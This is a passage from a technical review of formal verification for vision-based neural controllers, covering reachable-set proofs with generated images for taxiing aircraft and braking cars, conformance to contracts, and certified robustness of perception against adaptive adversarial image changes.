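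For the taxiing aircraft, the original method's final reachable set had 661 cells. Linking commands to states reduced it to 383, and unrolling two steps reduced it to 240. But computing time rose from 51 hours with one step to 3,955 hours with two.

Rounding weakened the results more in their second case, a car that brakes for a stopped vehicle. The car starts up to 60 metres away at up to 30 m/s and uses 20 images a second, each 32 by 32 pixels. Cai and colleagues divided its states into 10,000 cells, each 0.6 metres by 0.3 m/s. Analysing one step at a time, they couldn't prove any cell safe, even the one where the car is nearly stationary and about 60 metres from the stopped vehicle. Such a car moves at most 1.5 centimetres between images, but that can be enough to cross a cell boundary. It could then be anywhere in the new cell as far as the calculation is concerned, so in the calculation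 it can advance a whole cell per image, or 12 m/s.

Unrolling two steps proved 384 cells safe, and unrolling three proved 2,669. Simulations found collisions from another 3,463 cells, which left 3,868 undecided. When Cai and colleagues halved the control rate to 10 times a second, the undecided share fell from 39 to 7 per cent. The slower rate made the car slightly less safe, but it made the proof easier because the car moved further between roundings.

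### The largest systems verified by 2026

In *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems* (September 2026), Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett settled all 10,000 cells of this braking problem at the full control rate. They proved 6,536 cells safe and found collisions from the other 3,464, over a horizon of 238 steps, or 11.9 seconds. Better perception would not prevent most of the collisions, because even with full braking from the first frame, a car could not stop in time from about 32 per cent of the combinations of distance and speed.

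Most of the progress came from working backwards. The method computes reachable sets forwards for part of the run, then computes backwards from a collision to show that none of the states reached can lead to a collision in the time left. This settled 3,774 cells, compared with three for unrolling. The whole calculation took 1,043 GPU-hours (hours on a single graphics processor).

They also started on a version with colour images, for which nobody had reported results at this control rate. The GAN for this version was too large to verify, so they trained a new image model with only about 29,000 parameters. It takes the height of the sun, from the horizon to directly overhead, in place of meaningless random numbers, so a proof applies to conditions that an engineer can name. After 550 GPU-hours they had settled 82 per cent of the cells, and nearly all of the rest were still unanalysed.

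To get this far, they had to replace the perception network. The original uses attention, which relates distant parts of an image to each other, and verification tools compute only loose bounds for it. With about 10 GPU-hours for each network, the tool verified 120 cells with a small convolutional network and 10 with an attention network of the original size. The convolutional network was easier to verify but less accurate, with an average distance error of 0.38 metres compared with 0.17 for the attention network.

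*Action-Guided Reachability for Deterministic World Models of Vision-Based Systems* (Geng, Li and colleagues, 2025) handled larger images, of 96 by 96 pixels, but only for 20 steps. Its image model has no random inputs, so it produces one image for each state. Using this model instead of a GAN narrowed the computed range of each system's safety margin by a factor of 1.9 to 69, but the proof covers no variation in light, weather or the appearance of the obstacle. The researchers tested a braking car and three standard control problems. The hardest of these problems was balancing a pole on a cart, which has four state variables, and they settled 92 per cent of its starting states in 800 seconds.

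| Study | Images | Time covered | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Katz and colleagues | 8 × 16, grey | Any length | Aircraft stays near the centreline |
| Santa Cruz and Shoukry | 16 × 16, black and white | 20 steps | Aircraft avoids one unsafe region |
| Cai and colleagues | 32 × 32, grey | Until the car stops | 61% of cells settled |
| Geng and colleagues | 96 × 96, grey | 20 steps | 92% of pole-balancing starts settled |
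| Akinwande and colleagues | 32 × 32, grey | 238 steps | All cells settled |
| Akinwande and colleagues | 32 × 32, colour | 238 steps | 82% of cells settled so far |

The largest of these images has 9,216 pixels, about 1.5 per cent as many as a 1,000 by 600 picture. The scenes are also simple, each with one runway or one obstacle. The number of state variables is an even tighter limit because the number of cells grows exponentially with it, as in the contract grids of Hsieh and colleagues. Geng and colleagues avoid much of that work by splitting only the undecided cells.

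### How the proofs treat several frames

Joint verification can accept a bad estimate if later estimates correct it. Suppose the lane keeper's network understates the offset by 0.9 m when the car is 0.3 m left of the centre, and is exact everywhere else. The car can then reach an offset of 0.7 m, outside its 0.5 m invariant, so the estimate breaks the contract. The next estimate is exact and brings the car back to 0.45 m or less. A reachable-set calculation includes both movements and proves the car safe if the lane is wide enough. To prove this with a contract, engineers would first have to find a different invariant.

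As with a contract, the proof needs no assumption about how errors are correlated over time, because the image model's latent variables can take any values at each step, regardless of their earlier values. In conformal reachability, by contrast, the calibration runs determine how errors persist.

However, the calculation includes sequences that never occur. In the model of Akinwande and colleagues, the sun can jump from the horizon to directly overhead within a twentieth of a second. Including such jumps could make a safe system look unsafe, but not the reverse. Engineers could prevent them by making the sun's height part of the state and holding it constant, but the cells would then need another dimension.

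None of these studies uses a filter or tracker. Every controller acts on the current image alone, except that the braking controllers studied by Cai et al. and Akinwande et al. also receive the car's true speed. One could in principle add a filter, but its stored estimates would become extra state variables.

### From the image model to the camera

A proof about an image model applies to a real vehicle only as far as the model represents the vehicle's camera. Akinwande and colleagues acknowledge that no formal guarantee connects the model to the camera. They compared generated images with images from the CARLA simulator, using a similarity score that is 1 for identical images. Their colour model scored 0.82, but the GAN in the fully settled grey version scored only 0.45. The GAN's training images are unpublished, so it may have learned from different scenes. The most complete result therefore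 applies to images that hardly resemble the simulator's, let alone a real camera's.

Images needn't match pixel by pixel, though, as long as the controller reacts to them in the same way. If the command in every frame of a real drive lies within the range computed in the proof for the car's current cell, and the model of the car's motion is right, then the car stays inside the reachable sets. Engineers could use labelled images to test whether the commands lie within these ranges, much as they test conformance to a contract. Joint verification therefore still needs evidence about every frame, but the evidence now concerns how well the image model represents the camera.

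Geng and colleagues apply this idea in training by penalising differences between the controller's commands on real and generated images. In the mountain car problem, the penalty reduced the average difference between real and modelled runs from 3.05 to 0.07 per cent of the range of states. In the braking problem, the difference fell only from 5.28 to 4.45 per cent. These figures are averages, but a proof would need a bound on the largest difference.

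### Attackers who adapt from frame to frame

An attacker can choose each change to an image after watching how the vehicle reacted to the last one. Early defences certified each decision separately. *Certified Adversarial Robustness for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Lütjens, Everett and How, 2019) simulates a robot that chooses among 11 headings to avoid a pedestrian. A network predicts the future reward of each heading from positions and velocities, not from images. The method computes a lower bound on each prediction across all true positions consistent with the observed one, then picks the heading with the highest bound. The robot had fewer collisions as the method allowed for larger errors.

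The bound covers only the current observation. The network learned its predictions from accurate observations, so those predictions don't account for an attacker who will also distort later observations.

Randomised smoothing can certify large image networks. It runs the network on many copies of an image, each with random noise added, and takes the most common label or the median estimate. Slightly different images look much alike under heavy noise, so a small change to the image can shift the result only by a limited amount. The certificate bounds this shift for a single image.

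Extending such a certificate to a sequence raises two problems. First, if an attacker shifts each estimate by the largest amount the certificate allows, the car drifts to positions it would not otherwise have reached and captures images that nobody has certified. Second, the usual proof compares noise centred on the original image with noise centred on one altered image, but an adaptive attacker's alteration is not fixed in advance, because each change depends on the earlier noise and the vehicle's reactions to it.

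Kumar, Levine and Feizi (2022), in *Policy Smoothing for Provably Robust Reinforcement Learning*, solve this by certifying the total reward of a run instead of each action. The controller adds fresh random noise to every observation. The attacker has a budget B for the whole run, measured as the square root of the sum of the squared changes, and can spend it at any time in response to anything that has happened. If a run with noise but no attack succeeds with probability p, then under attack

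success probability ≥ Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − B/σ),

where σ is the standard deviation of the noise and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Individual actions may change under attack. For p = 0.99 and a budget equal to σ, the run still succeeds with a probability of at least 91 per cent. With twice that budget, the guarantee falls to 63 per cent. Applying the same bound to the probability of exceeding each level of reward gives a bound on the average reward.

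They tested the method on small control problems and video games such as Pong. For driving, the shared budget is a serious limitation. If every frame changes by the same amount, the budget used grows with the square root of the number of frames, so over an hour at 20 frames per second, each frame can use only 1/268 of the total. The certificate suits short runs or attacks that affect a few frames. It doesn't cover fog or a repainted line, which change images far more than any such budget permits.

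*Certified Robust Control under Adversarial Perturbations* (Yang, Kim and colleagues, 2023) combines smoothing with a controller for driving. A network estimates from an image how well the tyres will grip the road. Smoothing turns the estimate into an interval, and the controller chooses a speed and steering settings that keep the car stable for every grip value in the interval. The test images came from CARLA and two sets of real driving recordings, RTK and RobotCar.

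The attack made the road seem less slippery than it was, so the car would drive too fast. Without smoothing, the attack raised the measure of instability from 0 to 200 on all three sets of images. With smoothing, the measure stayed at 0, and the car drove about as fast as it did with neither smoothing nor an attack. A second version, which classifies the weather or road surface instead of estimating grip directly, did less well. The attack raised its instability to between 37.5 and 200, and smoothing at the best noise level for each set reduced this to between 6 and 19. The theorem for this version guarantees stability if the attack is within the certified size and the prediction for the original image is correct, so at least one of these conditions must sometimes have failed.

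For direct estimates, the theorem requires a known bound on the difference between the smoothed estimate and the true grip. Smoothing does not limit this difference, which is the nominal error. The certificate also covers only one frame at a time. This matters less for grip than for a lane keeper's offset, because steering doesn't change how slippery the road is. But two of the three image sets are recordings, in which the car's reaction could not affect the next image, so the tests don't show what an adaptive attacker could do in a closed loop.

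As of August 2026, certificates for whole trajectories were still an open problem, according to the survey *Security of Foundation-Model-Powered Embodied Agents* (Liu, Guo and colleagues, 2026). The survey calls for bounds on cumulative risk and for reachable sets that account for manipulated observations, because tiny changes in every frame can add up to a large drift.

### Retraining the network

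Developers retrain perception networks often, and contracts make each new version much easier to verify. The proof of correctness remains valid as long as the controller and the vehicle model stay the same, so engineers only have to test conformance again. For the finest lane-keeping grid of Hsieh and colleagues, this means running the new network on at least 48,000 labelled images. With joint verification, engineers have to repeat the whole calculation because a new network changes the range of commands in every cell. The calculation took 1,043 GPU-hours for the grey braking problem, and Akinwande and colleagues expect about 3,600 for the colour version.

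Engineers can sometimes keep the image model when they replace the perception network. Akinwande and colleagues fit theirs to images alone, in about 30 seconds, so it doesn't depend on the network. Geng and colleagues use the controller's reactions in training, so a new network also requires a new image model.

The conformance test takes less computation than joint verification, but it gives only a success rate on sampled images, whereas joint verification covers every image that the image model can produce. Engineers could combine the two by keeping the contract and using the image model only to check conformance. For each cell, a tool would compute the range of estimates over all generated images and compare it with the estimates that the contract allows. Santa Cruz and Shoukry's method is similar, but it limits commands instead of estimates. After retraining, engineers would need to check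 each cell once and would not need to compute reachable sets. However, the check would reject a bad estimate even if later frames would correct it, and the result would still apply only to generated images.
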